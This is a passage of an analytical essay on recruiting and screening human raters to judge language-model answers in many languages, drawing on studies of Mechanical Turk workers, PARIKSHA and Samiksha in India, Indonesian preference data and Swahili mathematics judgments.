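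The raters' harmfulness scores look less like random noise. For each rater, the researchers compared how much scores varied within one theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across a random selection of that rater's scores. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm than the other half. Removing the least consistent raters therefore pushed the results in one direction when it reversed the 18.6% of majority verdicts mentioned earlier. In a simulation with five raters per prompt, drawing only from the consistent half changed the majority label for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it for 11.

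The excluded raters may have had opinions despite these reversals. The prompts within a theme differed in severity, so a rater who carefully separated mild privacy requests from serious ones could have looked inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out such raters would improve a reward model.

Inconsistency depended more on the theme than on the rater, which is more useful for designing a skip rule. The variance between themes was about four and a half times the variance between raters, and education, age and other personal traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency. If ignorance of a subject behaves similarly, employers will do better to let raters decline particular prompts than to find and dismiss generally unreliable ones. That is a guess, because these ratings were about harm, not facts.

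Ghafouri and colleagues recommend giving raters an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, tracking how often they use it, and not penalising them for it. They also suggest showing raters some items twice. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Repetition would catch a rater who scores at random, but not one who knows no cardiology and always prefers the answer with more headings.

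### Physicians who could abstain

Physicians who rated answers for a German medical benchmark could abstain if they lacked the specific expertise to judge an answer confidently. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians judged answers by five language models to 3,800 questions from flashcards that medical students use to prepare for a state examination. Each answer was a word or short phrase that filled a gap in a sentence. The physicians marked it correct or incorrect, or abstained. The instructions made clear that abstaining was not a comment on the quality of the answer.

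The physicians abstained more often on harder questions. The table shows their median abstention rate and the range covering the middle half of their rates.

| Average difficulty, from 0 (easy) to 2 (hard) | Median abstention rate | Middle half of physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 2.68% | 0.81% to 4.12% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 4.73% | 1.60% to 12.73% |
| 1 to 1.5 | 5.97% | 2.93% to 33.04% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 13.74% | 7.48% to 41.33% |

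These rates are striking because the physicians had a reference answer on their screens. Judging by their affiliations, eight of the ten worked in neurology, while the questions came from general medical training. A medical degree alone evidently did not make them feel qualified to judge every answer, and a few of them declined a large share of the hardest ones. However, the link between difficulty and abstention is partly circular, because the physicians rated the difficulty themselves, and someone who doesn't know a topic will probably both call it hard and abstain. They also agreed poorly about difficulty (alpha of 0.21).

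Despite the abstentions, only 374 of 19,000 answers (2%) ended up without a label. Philipp and colleagues used the majority verdict of the physicians who did not abstain. All ten physicians judged a core set of 200 questions. Two judged each of the other questions, and the tenth physician stepped in when those two did not settle every answer.

Some labels, however, depended on one physician's judgment, because when one of two physicians abstained, the other's verdict counted as the majority. In 120 cases, an answer lost its label because the tenth physician's vote created a tie. Two agreeing physicians and one dissenter cannot tie, so each of those labels must have come from a single physician. Letting raters abstain works best when someone else can give a second opinion.

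Philipp and colleagues gave nine model judges the same options. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini never abstained in 19,000 verdicts each, and five others abstained at most 0.51% of the time. Two small models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B, abstained more often (6.41% and 4.23%) and agreed least with the physicians. Qwen3-4B abstained slightly more often on the easiest questions than on the hardest, so its abstentions would have been a poor guide to which answers needed a physician.

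The stronger models may have had less reason to abstain. On the core questions, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the physicians' consensus with a kappa of 0.69, compared with 0.71 between a typical physician and the other nine. But about 12% of its verdicts still differed from the consensus, and it flagged none of them as uncertain. The prompt may have discouraged abstention, since it told every model to act as a medical expert and then allowed abstention only for lack of medical expertise. The models also ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning.

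Nobody asked the physicians to guess after they abstained. Their guesses would have shown how many bad and good labels the option to abstain kept out of the data.

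## Recruiting raters on Mechanical Turk and beyond

Letting raters skip a question helps only if someone else can answer it, and in most languages someone who can is hard to find. For years, many researchers looked first on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where employers were called requesters. Amazon closed the site on September 30, 2026. More than 500,000 people had once signed up, according to *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026), an essay by a former worker. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* names Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific among the companies that now recruit people to train models. The old results from Mechanical Turk are still useful because researchers tested its workers more openly than anyone has tested those companies' workers.

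### A pilot in six languages

In *Beyond Counting Datasets*, Yu, Asai and colleagues (2022) hired Mechanical Turk workers to read product reviews in English, Spanish, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. Workers marked each review as very negative, somewhat negative, somewhat positive or very positive, and the reviewer's star rating served as the gold label. The researchers left out three-star reviews to avoid ambiguity, used 20 reviews per language and let up to ten workers judge each one. Workers needed a 95% acceptance rate on earlier tasks and had to be in the United States or one of the five countries with the most speakers of the language.

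Workers recruited for languages other than English also had to translate an English sentence explaining that Washington, D.C., formally the District of Columbia, is the US capital but is not in Washington State. The instructions forbade translation software, and the researchers had picked this sentence because several translation programs handled it badly. Native speakers then compared the workers' translations with the output of Google Translate, Microsoft Bing Translator and DeepL.

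For four of the languages, the researchers posted the tasks again for workers who held Mechanical Turk's own language qualification, at an extra dollar per assignment. In the table, "correct" means the worker could at least tell a positive review from a negative one.

| Language | Correct, no qualification | Correct, with qualification | Copied translations, without and with | Verdicts collected with qualification, of 200 |
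|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77.0% | – | – | – |
| Spanish | 51.5% | 95.0% | 6, 0 | 140 |
| German | 48.5% | 95.0% | 11, 0 | 40 |
| French | 57.0% | 100% | 8, 2 | 60 |
| Japanese | 65.5% | – | 10, – | – |
| Chinese | 53.5% | 80.0% | 5, 0 | 30 |

The unscreened workers in German, Spanish and Chinese did about as well as guessing, which would score 50%. Someone who can't tell whether a German customer liked a pair of shoes is unlikely to be able to judge which of two German answers is better argued.

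Yu and colleagues report that the qualification improved performance by up to 40%, but their results by language show gains of 26.5 to 46.5 percentage points, with an average of 40. They also report that 33% of workers without the qualification pasted in machine translations, compared with 7% of those with it. The 33% is probably too low. Each submission covered ten reviews, so the 40 copied translations were out of about 100 submissions, or 40%. Getting 33% requires a total of 120, which would include the English submissions, where there was no translation to copy.

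The results for qualified raters come from very few people. The 7% rate of copied translations represents two of 27 submissions, and the German score of 95% is based on four. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusion needs a larger study. Still, in Spanish, which had 14 submissions, the gap between near-guessing and 95% is too wide to attribute to luck.

Language may not have been the whole problem. Unscreened workers got 23% of the English reviews wrong, and presumably most of them could read English. If carelessness was equally common in the other languages, it would account for about half of the errors there. The qualified workers also did better in Spanish, German and French than the unscreened workers did in English, so the qualification probably selected for conscientiousness as well as fluency.

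Screening also slowed the work. Workers finished the tasks in every language within seven hours when the qualification was not required, but all four sets of tasks expired unfinished after four days when it was. Workers on a web forum did not know how to obtain the qualification, and Yu and colleagues assume that many fluent workers never had it.

All six languages are well resourced. In 2022, Amazon offered the qualification for only four of them, plus Brazilian Portuguese, so a requester who needed Tamil or Amharic speakers had no comparable qualification to use.

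### Which languages the workers knew

Amazon published no figures on its workers' languages, so Pavlick, Post and colleagues collected their own for *The Language Demographics of Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2014). For each of the 100 languages with the most Wikipedia articles, they paid workers 15 cents to translate ten words into English. Two of the ten were test words with known translations. Over three and a half months, 5,281 people took part, including 1,998 in India and 866 in the United States.

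Pavlick and colleagues recommended 13 languages as good candidates for research: Dutch, French, German, Gujarati, Italian, Kannada, Malayalam, Portuguese, Romanian, Serbian, Spanish, Tagalog and Telugu. Each language had at least 50 active workers in countries where people plausibly speak it. Those workers got at least 70% of the known words right and finished all 10,000 words within two weeks. Hindi and Tamil had many fast workers, but their accuracy was below 70%. Yoruba had accurate workers but few of them, and Wolof had none.

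French, German and Spanish were on that list, but eight years later the unscreened workers in all three languages scored close to chance, so a platform's reputation for a language can apparently go out of date.

Pavlick and colleagues also compared workers in plausible countries with workers elsewhere. The table gives the number of workers in each group and their average accuracy on the known words.

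| Language | Plausible countries | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| German | 91 workers, 82% | 41 workers, 77% |
| Irish | 54 workers, 74% | 47 workers, 71% |
| Russian | 67 workers, 15% | 27 workers, 12% |
| Amharic | 16 workers, 14% | 99 workers, 1% |

Of the 99 people who tried Amharic from somewhere implausible, 70 were in India and took the job because it paid. Pavlick and colleagues also consider the Irish result implausible, since 36 of the 47 outsiders were in India, and attribute it to translation software. Using such software probably failed for Amharic because Google Translate did not add the language until 2016. The Russian result is odd because people in Russia and Moldova can surely translate more than 15% of common Russian words, so the known answers for Russian may have been faulty.

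Later requesters faced the same shortage. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) invited Mechanical Turk workers to check translations in whichever of 107 languages they knew best. Workers sent 169 responses in three days, covering 44 languages with an average of fewer than four responses each, and none for the other 63.

Prolific, a platform popular with academics, does publish its workers' first languages. Yu and colleagues counted its active workers in January 2022: 93,056 had English as a first language, 108 Tamil, 89 Swahili and 25 Amharic. Japanese had 95, hardly more than Welsh (89). So a language can have a great deal of digital text and a national industry behind it and still have almost no raters on a given platform.

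### Yoruba and Japanese summaries

This shortage affected *Beyond N-Grams* (Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty, 2025), a study that called for the kind of judgment preference data require. The researchers wanted raters in eight languages (Arabic, Chinese, Hebrew, Japanese, Spanish, Turkish, Ukrainian and Yoruba) to read a news article and two machine-written summaries, then score each summary from 1 to 4 for coherence and completeness.

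They hired raters through Mechanical Turk, restricted by location, and added students who passed a questionnaire. They could not recruit native Yoruba and Japanese speakers in their home countries, citing "various restrictions and sourcing difficulties", so they hired native speakers living abroad. They had 36 raters in total across the eight languages.

The Yoruba raters supplied 1,296 scores and agreed with each other about as well as raters in the other languages (alpha of 0.40 for coherence and 0.49 for completeness, against averages of 0.40 and 0.47). So raters abroad were a workable substitute here, though agreement in the other languages was also modest. A Yoruba speaker in London can tell that a summary has dropped the main point, but their judgment is weaker evidence of what sounds natural in Ibadan. Coyne wants a representative sample for that sort of question.

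Recruitment went worse for Japanese, for which Mondshine and colleagues collected only 188 scores because, they explain, they had a single Japanese worker. Yet they report an alpha of 0.61 for Japanese coherence, among the highest in the study, and expected clearer results for Japanese because of it. Alpha measures agreement between raters, so it cannot be calculated from one person's scores. Perhaps other raters took part and the explanation refers only to people living in Japan, but without that clarification the figure is not evidence of reliability.

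### The wider shortage

In *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, Marivate (2026) argues that developers can now extend models to new languages much faster than anyone can find people to evaluate the results. Africa has 2,144 languages by the count Marivate uses. At least 150 have some speech recognition, 64 appear in a major benchmark, and a regional language model covers 20. Similarly, a collection for Southeast Asia covers 36 of about 1,300 indigenous languages, and benchmarks for the Americas cover fewer than 25 of over 1,000.

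These figures count languages with technology, not people able to rate it, so they support the argument only indirectly. A language could lack a benchmark because nobody paid for one, even if people could rate its technology. Marivate's better point is that fewer people can judge whether a chatbot's Hausa answer is accurate, natural and culturally appropriate than can mark names in a Hausa sentence, because judging the answer takes much more than literacy. Marivate works within African language research, describes the paper as a narrative review, and invites researchers from other regions to contest it.

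Yu and colleagues found that the number of datasets in a language rose with the number of Prolific workers who speak it (a correlation of 0.58) and with the number of research papers from countries where it is spoken (0.57). For datasets that people labelled by hand, the correlation with research papers was 0.71. That fits the idea that a project needs at least one researcher who knows the language, although wealth could explain both the papers and the datasets.

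Pay is part of why raters are hard to recruit. *Don't Rule Out Monolingual Speakers* (2021) hired Mechanical Turk workers to describe short animations and images. It paid workers in the United States $12 an hour and workers in India, who wrote in Hindi and Tamil, $1.20 an hour for the same job. The Indian rate was above Delhi's minimum wage of $1 an hour, but it still had to compete with whatever other work a literate Tamil speaker with a computer could do.

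*Building Better* (Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad, 2024) reports a survey of people who build language resources, with 81 responses covering more than 70 languages. More than 67% of respondents had at least once not received proper credit, meaning pay for annotation or authorship for a substantial contribution. Some had received company merchandise for months of work. Among those who had spent between a day and more than a month annotating, 40% reported negative experiences. The respondents were mostly researchers reached through professional networks, so the percentages may not hold for ordinary raters, but they do show that unpaid labour supports part of this field. Some organisations have tried to do better, such as Karya in India, which pays rural workers for language data.

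Respondents also said that when researchers can't find speakers online, some hire people from the broader region, who may not speak the variety in question. Ousidhoum and colleagues give the example of projects that treat North African Arabic as a single dialect. An Egyptian rater who is fluent in Arabic may still be unqualified to rate an answer in Algerian Arabic.

### Screening raters in a language the requester can't read

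A requester who knows no Yoruba cannot judge a rater's Yoruba in an interview. Some developers go ahead without anyone qualified. Catalan (2025), in *A Gamified Evaluation and Recruitment Platform for Low Resource Language Machine Translation*, describes a team that built a translation system for Spanish, Aragonese, Asturian and Aranese and conceded that none of its members could check the translations. Requesters who want to screen raters have several methods, each with a weakness.

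Filtering by location is the cheapest way to screen raters. It would have removed most of the people who guessed at Amharic in 2014, but Yu and colleagues used such a filter in 2022 and still got scores near 50%. Workers can also disguise their internet addresses, and living in a country doesn't mean speaking all its languages.

Translation tests require more from the requester, who needs one good reference translation, which a professional can supply once. In the 2022 pilot, an automatic score of similarity to the reference correlated at 0.79 with native speakers' ratings, so a computer could do much of the marking. When Yu and colleagues kept only submissions with an acceptable translation that did not match a translation program's output, accuracy on the reviews rose from 63.5% to 81.0%. The 63.5% matches the average over all non-English submissions, including those from qualified workers,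 so the test may have added less than it seems. Native speakers also judged which translations were acceptable, and the requester here doesn't have any.

Workers have long used software to cheat on translation tests. Pavlick and colleagues displayed the words as images to prevent copying, but workers could still type them into Google Translate. The researchers then removed the 500 people whose answers matched Google's more than 70% of the time. They couldn't demand zero overlap, because Google's translations were usually right and an honest translator would often match them. Matching works best when the software makes a recognisable mistake. In the 2022 pilot, two practically identical German submissions translated "formally" as if it were "formerly", the same error Google Translate made. A current language model would probably get that sentence right and could word it differently for each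 worker, leaving no shared error or wording to detect.

Known-answer items test the rating task itself. The requester mixes in questions with settled answers and drops workers who miss too many. Pavlick and colleagues avoided writing these questions by taking them automatically from the links between Wikipedia's language versions, which cost nothing but may have produced the strange Russian result. Mondshine and colleagues had Google's Gemini write a comprehension question about each article, and relied on these questions to check the language skills of the Yoruba and Japanese speakers they hired abroad. The questions guard against people who click at random, but a worker could paste the article and question into Gemini or a similar model. If Gemini misreads a Yoruba article, its expected answer may also be wrong, and workers who understood the article would be marked incorrect.

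Their study suggests another source of known answers. To widen the range of scores, they used a computer to damage a third of the summaries, for example by swapping names or inserting an unrelated sentence. A requester who can't read the language can do the same and then check that raters prefer the intact version.

Translation aids weaken such tests, as a calculation with illustrative numbers shows. Suppose the test has ten two-option questions and a pass mark of eight. The third row uses the accuracy that Ki and colleagues' participants reached with the question table.

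| Applicant | Chance of a right answer | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 90% | 93% |
| Unqualified, guessing | 50% | 5% |
| Unqualified, using a translation aid | 76.5% | 57% |

Suppose 115 people apply, as they did for Amharic in 2014, and only the 16 in plausible countries are qualified. About 15 of those 16 pass. If the other 99 guess, about five of them pass, and roughly three quarters of the resulting pool is qualified. If they use the software aid instead, about 57 of them pass, and the qualified share falls to a fifth. The damage would be small in a language with many qualified applicants, so screening fails worst for languages whose speakers are hardest to find. A longer test with a higher pass mark helps until the software becomes as accurate as a fluent reader.

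Raters who use AI throughout the job give verdicts that are about as good as the software's on facts and probably worse on tone. But the requester has then paid a person to relay the software's output, and may treat it as independent evidence of what speakers of the language think. Raters who use AI only to pass the test are worse, because they then judge answers by length and layout.

A 2023 study by researchers in Switzerland, cited by The Next Web, estimated that up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers were using AI models for their tasks. Models have improved greatly since then, which makes using them more tempting. The rate among raters could still be lower, because clicking on one of two answers is quicker than consulting a model.

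Catalan proposes a recruitment platform that would disable copying and pasting and run an AI-text detector on anything an evaluator writes. Nobody has tested the design. It would not stop someone from photographing the screen with a phone, and there is no text to check when a rater only chooses between two answers. Pavlick and colleagues suggested logging the time per task, keystrokes and switches between windows, but raters could also evade this with a second device. They also proposed a listening test for workers who know no English. By Marivate's count, speech recognition exists for at least 150 African languages. The test may still work for many of the African languages without it, but hardly any of those have raters on a platform.

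The remaining method is referral, through personal contacts or groups such as Masakhane, a grassroots network of African language researchers. Unlike the tests, referral gives the requester someone who reads the language and can write known-answer items, spot the wrong dialect and vouch for colleagues. But the requester has to trust that person's judgment, and people may be reluctant to fail a friend. Marivate warns that volunteers tire and drop out, and that international campaigns tend to attract emigrants and the well connected more than speakers at home. Volunteers have no financial reason to cheat, but after months without pay they have little reason to read the answers closely. Ousidhoum and colleagues recommend legally binding contracts for community annotators and an agreement on authorship before the work begins.

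## Ninety thousand judgments in ten Indian languages

A developer who can't find raters on an open platform can hire an organisation that already has them. One is Karya, a company in India that pays people, many of them in rural and marginalised communities, to record, translate and label language data. Karya reports that its Indian workforce grew from just over 50,000 to 130,000 in 2025, and that it has paid more than $3.2 million in wages to date. That is about $25 per worker, so the work must be occasional for most of them.

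In 2024, Karya's raters took part in an unusually large test of language models outside English. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), a joint project of Microsoft and Karya, evaluated 30 models in Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Punjabi, Tamil and Telugu. Twenty had been adapted for Indian languages, and the other ten included OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.

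Native speakers wrote 20 prompts for each language, with five on health, five on finance and ten on culture. One finance question was how a debit card differs from a credit card. A Kannada question was why film actors do not become prominent in politics in Karnataka when they do in neighbouring states. The writers worked separately in each language instead of translating a common set.

The raters compared 21,690 pairs of answers. They also scored 2,880 single answers on three qualities, which makes 8,640 scores. Three people did each comparison and each scoring, for a total of 90,990 judgments. Karya's *LLM Evaluation for Microsoft* reports that the work took three weeks. All the judgments were of answers to only 200 prompts.

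The raters worked on smartphones and earned Rs. 10 per item. Each item took about five minutes, so they made about Rs. 120 an hour, or roughly $1.45 at the time. This was slightly more than the $1.20 an hour that Mechanical Turk workers in India had earned for describing images a few years earlier. Each judgment cost about 12 cents, while Xu and colleagues had paid their specialists $3.25 per question.

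All the raters were native speakers of the language they judged, and Karya trained and screened them. Watts and colleagues collected no other information about them, such as schooling or occupation, so there is no record of what they knew about health or finance.

### Comparing a pair and scoring one answer

In the pair format, raters read a prompt and two answers, then chose the better answer or declared a tie. They also explained their choice in a voice recording of 20 to 35 seconds, which is easier than typing on a phone.

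In the other format, raters saw one answer. They could mark it as gibberish, which gave it the lowest score on everything. Otherwise they scored its language from 0 to 2 and its success at the task from 0 to 2, and noted whether it contained any false statement. Raters were to judge language separately from truth, so a false answer in perfect Tamil should get full marks for language. The maximum score was five points, including one for containing nothing false.

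Watts and colleagues took the majority verdict of the three raters and recorded a tie if all three disagreed about a pair. GPT-4 judged the same items with similar instructions.

The table shows how well the raters agreed with each other and with GPT-4, measured by Fleiss's kappa.

| Prompts | Pairs: among raters | Pairs: raters and GPT-4 | Single answers: among raters | Single answers: raters and GPT-4 |
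|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Culture | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

Watts and colleagues treat a kappa above 0.45 as strong agreement, a much more lenient threshold than the usual 0.67. Two raters gave the same verdict on a pair 70% of the time, choosing from three options. When the researchers repeated a tenth of the pairs with the answers swapped, over 90% of the verdicts stayed the same, so the raters were not simply picking whichever answer came first.

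GPT-4 did worst on single answers about culture. On pairs, it agreed least with the raters in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi, and on single answers in Bengali and Odia. Differences in the instructions may explain part of the gap on single answers. The raters' guidelines counted any untrue statement as a hallucination, while GPT-4's prompt defined hallucinations as departures from the "input content provided", which here was a one- or two-sentence question.

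The raters also agreed with each other less about culture, at least on pairs, even though native speakers might seem best qualified to judge it. The prompts may be the reason, because whether actors are really absent from Karnataka's politics is more open to argument than the difference between a debit card and a credit card. Native speakers also don't necessarily know their own cultural history. One Hindi prompt asked how the poetry of Kabir, a medieval mystic, had shaped the identity of Hindi speakers.

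### Bad language and false statements

The scores for single answers show what raters can notice when they are fluent in a language. Each row of this table averages the scores of 20 answers by one model.

| Model and language | Raters: language, out of 2 | Raters: answers with nothing false | Raters: total, out of 5 | GPT-4: total, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Odia | 0 | 0% | 0 | 4.60 |
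| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Hindi | 1.95 | 75% | 4.50 | 4.80 |
| Llamavaad, Hindi | 1.25 | 0% | 2.25 | 4.75 |
| Airavata, Hindi | 1.85 | 15% | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| Misal, Marathi | 1.80 | 15% | 2.35 | 2.55 |

The raters gave zero to all 20 Odia answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, which means they considered its Odia unacceptable. GPT-4 gave the same answers 4.60 out of 5. Any native speaker could have prevented GPT-4's mistake, but medical or financial training would not have helped a rater who didn't know Odia.

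The raters also found false statements in fluent text. They gave Airavata, a model adapted for Hindi, almost full marks for its Hindi, yet flagged something false in 17 of its 20 answers. Misal, a Marathi model, had similar results. Karya's raters did better than Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, who noticed few errors in confidently worded English. But Karya's raters were asked a separate question about the truth of each answer, and the models made many errors, some probably obvious. Without gold labels, nobody can tell how many errors the raters missed or how many true statements they flagged as false.

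The same raters sometimes put two models in the opposite order when they compared answers instead of scoring them singly. In the single scores, GPT-3.5 Turbo came fifth of the 20 Hindi models and Llamavaad, another adapted model, came sixteenth. In the comparisons, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell to seventeenth, with an Elo rating of 1024, and Llamavaad rose to thirteenth, with 1169. Those ratings give Llamavaad an expected score of 70% against GPT-3.5 Turbo, although raters had found something false in every Llamavaad answer and had also given it lower marks for language than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

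Length might explain this reversal, but fluency can't, since Llamavaad's Hindi was worse. The raters slightly preferred longer answers, a little more than GPT-4 did, until the difference exceeded 100 words. From reading some of the examples, Watts and colleagues report that people also tended to prefer answers that were friendlier, better formatted, more colloquial and illustrated with examples. They did not investigate the Hindi reversal itself. Developers usually train on comparisons, and training on these would have favored the model that made false statements more often.

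### Choosing between two false answers

Watts and colleagues then looked at pairs in which the human raters had marked both answers as containing a hallucination. GPT-4 still chose a winner in 87% of these pairs, while the raters did so in 53%. The researchers take this as a sign that people detect hallucinations better and have higher standards for a good answer, and that GPT-4 is more easily misled by falsehoods stated confidently.

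Choosing a winner was often the right thing to do, so the 53% is not an error rate. An answer could be in this group because it contained one false statement or because it was gibberish. A rater comparing a good explanation of diabetes that had one wrong number with a page of nonsense should prefer the explanation. The guidelines told raters to prefer an answer that was 30% to 40% relevant over one that was garbage. They also told raters to choose "both are equal" only when necessary, so some raters may have picked a winner when they would rather have declared a tie.

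If the 53% refers to majority verdicts, the voting rule also affects it. If three raters each chose the first answer, the second answer or a tie at random, with equal chances, each would name a winner two thirds of the time. But at least two would name the same winner in only 14 of the 27 combinations, or 52%, and the rest would count as ties. GPT-4 voted alone, so the rule couldn't turn any of its verdicts into ties. The rule doesn't explain the whole gap, because three raters who each named a winner 87% of the time, again at random, would still produce a majority winner in 81% of pairs.

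The most important limitation of the 53% figure is that it covers only the errors that raters noticed. If a false claim about insulin looked true to two of the three people who scored it, the answer counted as free of hallucinations, and the pair never entered the calculation. These cases matter most for raters who know the language but not the subject, because such raters would choose the false answer believing it to be true.

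It does show that raters who can see that both answers are flawed will often still prefer one. Such a preference is useful for training if the winner has fewer or milder errors, but the reward model also learns to give a higher score to an answer that its own raters had marked as false. A tie avoids this, and so would a third option for rejecting both answers. PARIKSHA's tie option had to cover two good answers, two bad answers and pairs the rater couldn't analyse, which a developer would want to treat differently.

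### Looking things up

Three raters from each language described their experience afterwards. Most had never worked with language models' answers before. They found comparing answers easier and quicker than scoring them one at a time, because they did not have to assess every aspect of an answer. Some found the idea of a hallucination hard to grasp, and they had to search online to check for one, which took longer. In Odia and Tamil, grammatical errors made many answers tiring to read.

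These comments may explain some of the difference between the two formats. The researchers capped answers at 300 words, so a pair could take three minutes to read at 200 words a minute. Recording the reason takes another half a minute, which leaves about 90 seconds of the average five minutes for choosing and any searches. Being asked outright whether an answer is false makes raters check it, whereas they can choose the better of two answers without checking either.

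Searching also works better in some languages than in others. A Hindi speaker checking a claim about fixed deposits will find plenty of pages in Hindi, but an Odia speaker will find fewer in Odia and may have to read English ones.

All the raters who gave feedback said the work was interesting because it helped them learn new concepts. This suggests that they sometimes first encountered an idea in the answer they were supposed to check.

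### Native speakers on health questions

A follow-up project, Samiksha, asked raters directly which qualities they felt able to judge. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes how Karya's workers wrote 810 health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Three models answered them, and 23 native speakers rated the answers for Rs. 20 per answer, again recording their reasons aloud. The project also involved Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in AI.

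The questions came from ordinary life. One person with dengue asked whether papaya leaves would help, and another asked how to control diabetes without tablets. Raters marked each answer "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for clarity, helpfulness, completeness and accuracy. For accuracy, they only had to give a general impression of whether the information seemed trustworthy and correct. Even so, they said accuracy was hard to judge and that they felt more confident about clarity, relevance and conciseness.

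Hamna and colleagues conclude that accuracy and safety need separate criteria for experts. They also write that the human raters penalised factual errors, even subtle ones, more than the model judges did. This claim is harder to accept because they deliberately wrote no reference answers. The human raters gave lower and more varied scores than the models, which could mean that they noticed more errors or were less sure of themselves.

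The same gap in knowledge affected translation. The workers also had to translate questions from a real health chatbot into their own languages, and they struggled with specialised terms that even a fluent speaker might not know. One question asked which vaccines are given along with "Penta", a combined vaccine for infants. Another asked "how to take the shadow pill", which is probably a literal translation of Chhaya, a contraceptive that the Indian government distributes and whose name means "shadow".

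Knowing the subject but not the language and its setting leads to different failures. In an example from the Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, a woman writes in a mixture of Hindi and English that her husband sometimes hits her. She doesn't want him jailed and asks how she can be safe. A chatbot replies in English, citing section 4 of a domestic violence law and telling her to complain to an official or apply to a magistrate. According to the article, the reply ignores both her dilemma and her language, which a Hindi speaker would notice at once.

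The article also calls the reply technically correct, which isn't quite true. Section 4 covers reports to the official, but applications to a magistrate come under section 12. Few readers would catch this error in any language. The article proposes better replies that draw on a helpline counsellor and legal organisations, people who know both the law and how a frightened caller talks.

Samiksha has since grown to more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and more than 100,000 human evaluations. The Collective Intelligence Project had specialists review a sample of these and says the community raters' verdicts aligned with expert judgment, but it gives no figures. A separate figure for accuracy would be valuable because the raters had doubted they could judge it. Anthropic is working with the same two organisations on tests in farming and law, and has brought in specialists from two Indian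 nonprofits, Digital Green and Adalat AI.

### Indonesian answers rated for relevance and fluency

Some projects avoid the difficulty by not asking raters about accuracy. *INDOPREF* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) presents 4,099 preference judgments in Indonesian. Its 522 Indonesian prompts cover ten kinds of task, including mathematics, programming, summaries and creative writing. Five models answered each prompt. Two groups of native speakers scored every answer from 1 to 5 for relevance and for fluency, and picked a favourite.

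The researchers derived the pairs from these ratings, although the paper describes the data as explicit pairwise judgments. Five answers make ten pairs, so 522 prompts could have produced 5,220 pairs. A fifth of these are missing, possibly because the two answers had equal scores.

The two groups agreed closely, with an alpha of 0.965 for relevance and 0.862 for fluency. Agreement among PARIKSHA's raters was about 0.5. The statistics aren't directly comparable, because alpha can count near misses on a five-point scale as partial agreement, and PARIKSHA's raters had only a few categories. But relevance and fluency are also the two qualities that a native speaker can judge without knowing the subject.

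Relevance meant how well an answer addressed the intent of the prompt. A strict rater could decide that a wrong solution to an equation doesn't address it, while a lenient rater could give full marks to any tidy attempt. The data have no separate score for correctness, so we can't tell which reading was more common. Many of the mathematics, logic and programming prompts have a single right answer, so Wiyono and colleagues could have measured what native speakers can and can't judge by counting how often the preferred answer was correct. They acknowledge that they had few annotators, from a narrow section of the population.

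### Two raters who knew Swahili and mathematics

Raters with both kinds of knowledge don't necessarily agree either. In *Show Your Work in Swahili*, Lundin, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) presented Fikiria, a model that solves school mathematics problems and explains its reasoning in Swahili. They compared it with GPT-4o on 54 problems. Two of the researchers judged the results. Both were native speakers with scientific or technical training, one based in Kenya and the other in Tanzania. Lundin and colleagues explain that people who know mathematics and speak fluent Swahili are hard to find.

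Each judge saw two unlabelled solutions and either chose the better one or called a tie. The criteria were whether the final answer was correct, whether the steps supported it, whether a Swahili-speaking student would find the solution clear, and whether the Swahili was natural. The judges agreed on only 41% of the problems.

Most of the disagreement came from ties. One judge declared a tie on 51% of the problems and the other never did, so they could not have agreed on more than 49%. When both named a winner, they agreed about 84% of the time, though some of that agreement would have happened by chance because both usually preferred GPT-4o. The judges seem to have differed more about when a difference was large enough to report than about which solution was better. A rule about ties, with some practice applying it, might have raised their overall agreement considerably from 41%, even if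 they knew no more Swahili or mathematics. They did have a short practice round, but it evidently did not resolve when to declare a tie.

Their reasons show that one verdict can combine judgments of language and mathematics. In 12 of the 22 cases where they preferred Fikiria, the main reason was better Swahili. When they preferred GPT-4o, they mostly cited a clearer explanation or better reasoning, and mentioned better Swahili only 10% of the time. A rater who knew Swahili but little mathematics would presumably have given more weight to the language and chosen Fikiria more often. Someone who knew the mathematics but read the solutions in translation would have missed Fikiria's main advantage.

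On a set of 250 problems marked automatically, Fikiria got 79.2% right and GPT-4o got 68.0%, partly because the marking program rejected GPT-4o's answers when they contained stray characters such as a dollar sign. The human judges could ignore these characters and could also assess whether the steps made sense, which the program did not check.

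## What replaces native raters: translated data and model judges

Pavlick and colleagues found no Mechanical Turk workers for Wolof in 2014, although about 23 million people speak it, mostly in Senegal. A developer who can't find raters in a language can machine-translate English training data, use a language model as the judge, or do both. Researchers at the French telecoms company Orange (Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues, 2026) did both for a family of Wolof models released in October 2026. They explain in *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* that they wanted customer-service models that could run on local machines, because commercial models are often too expensive or conflict with rules on where data may go.

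### English preferences for a Wolof model

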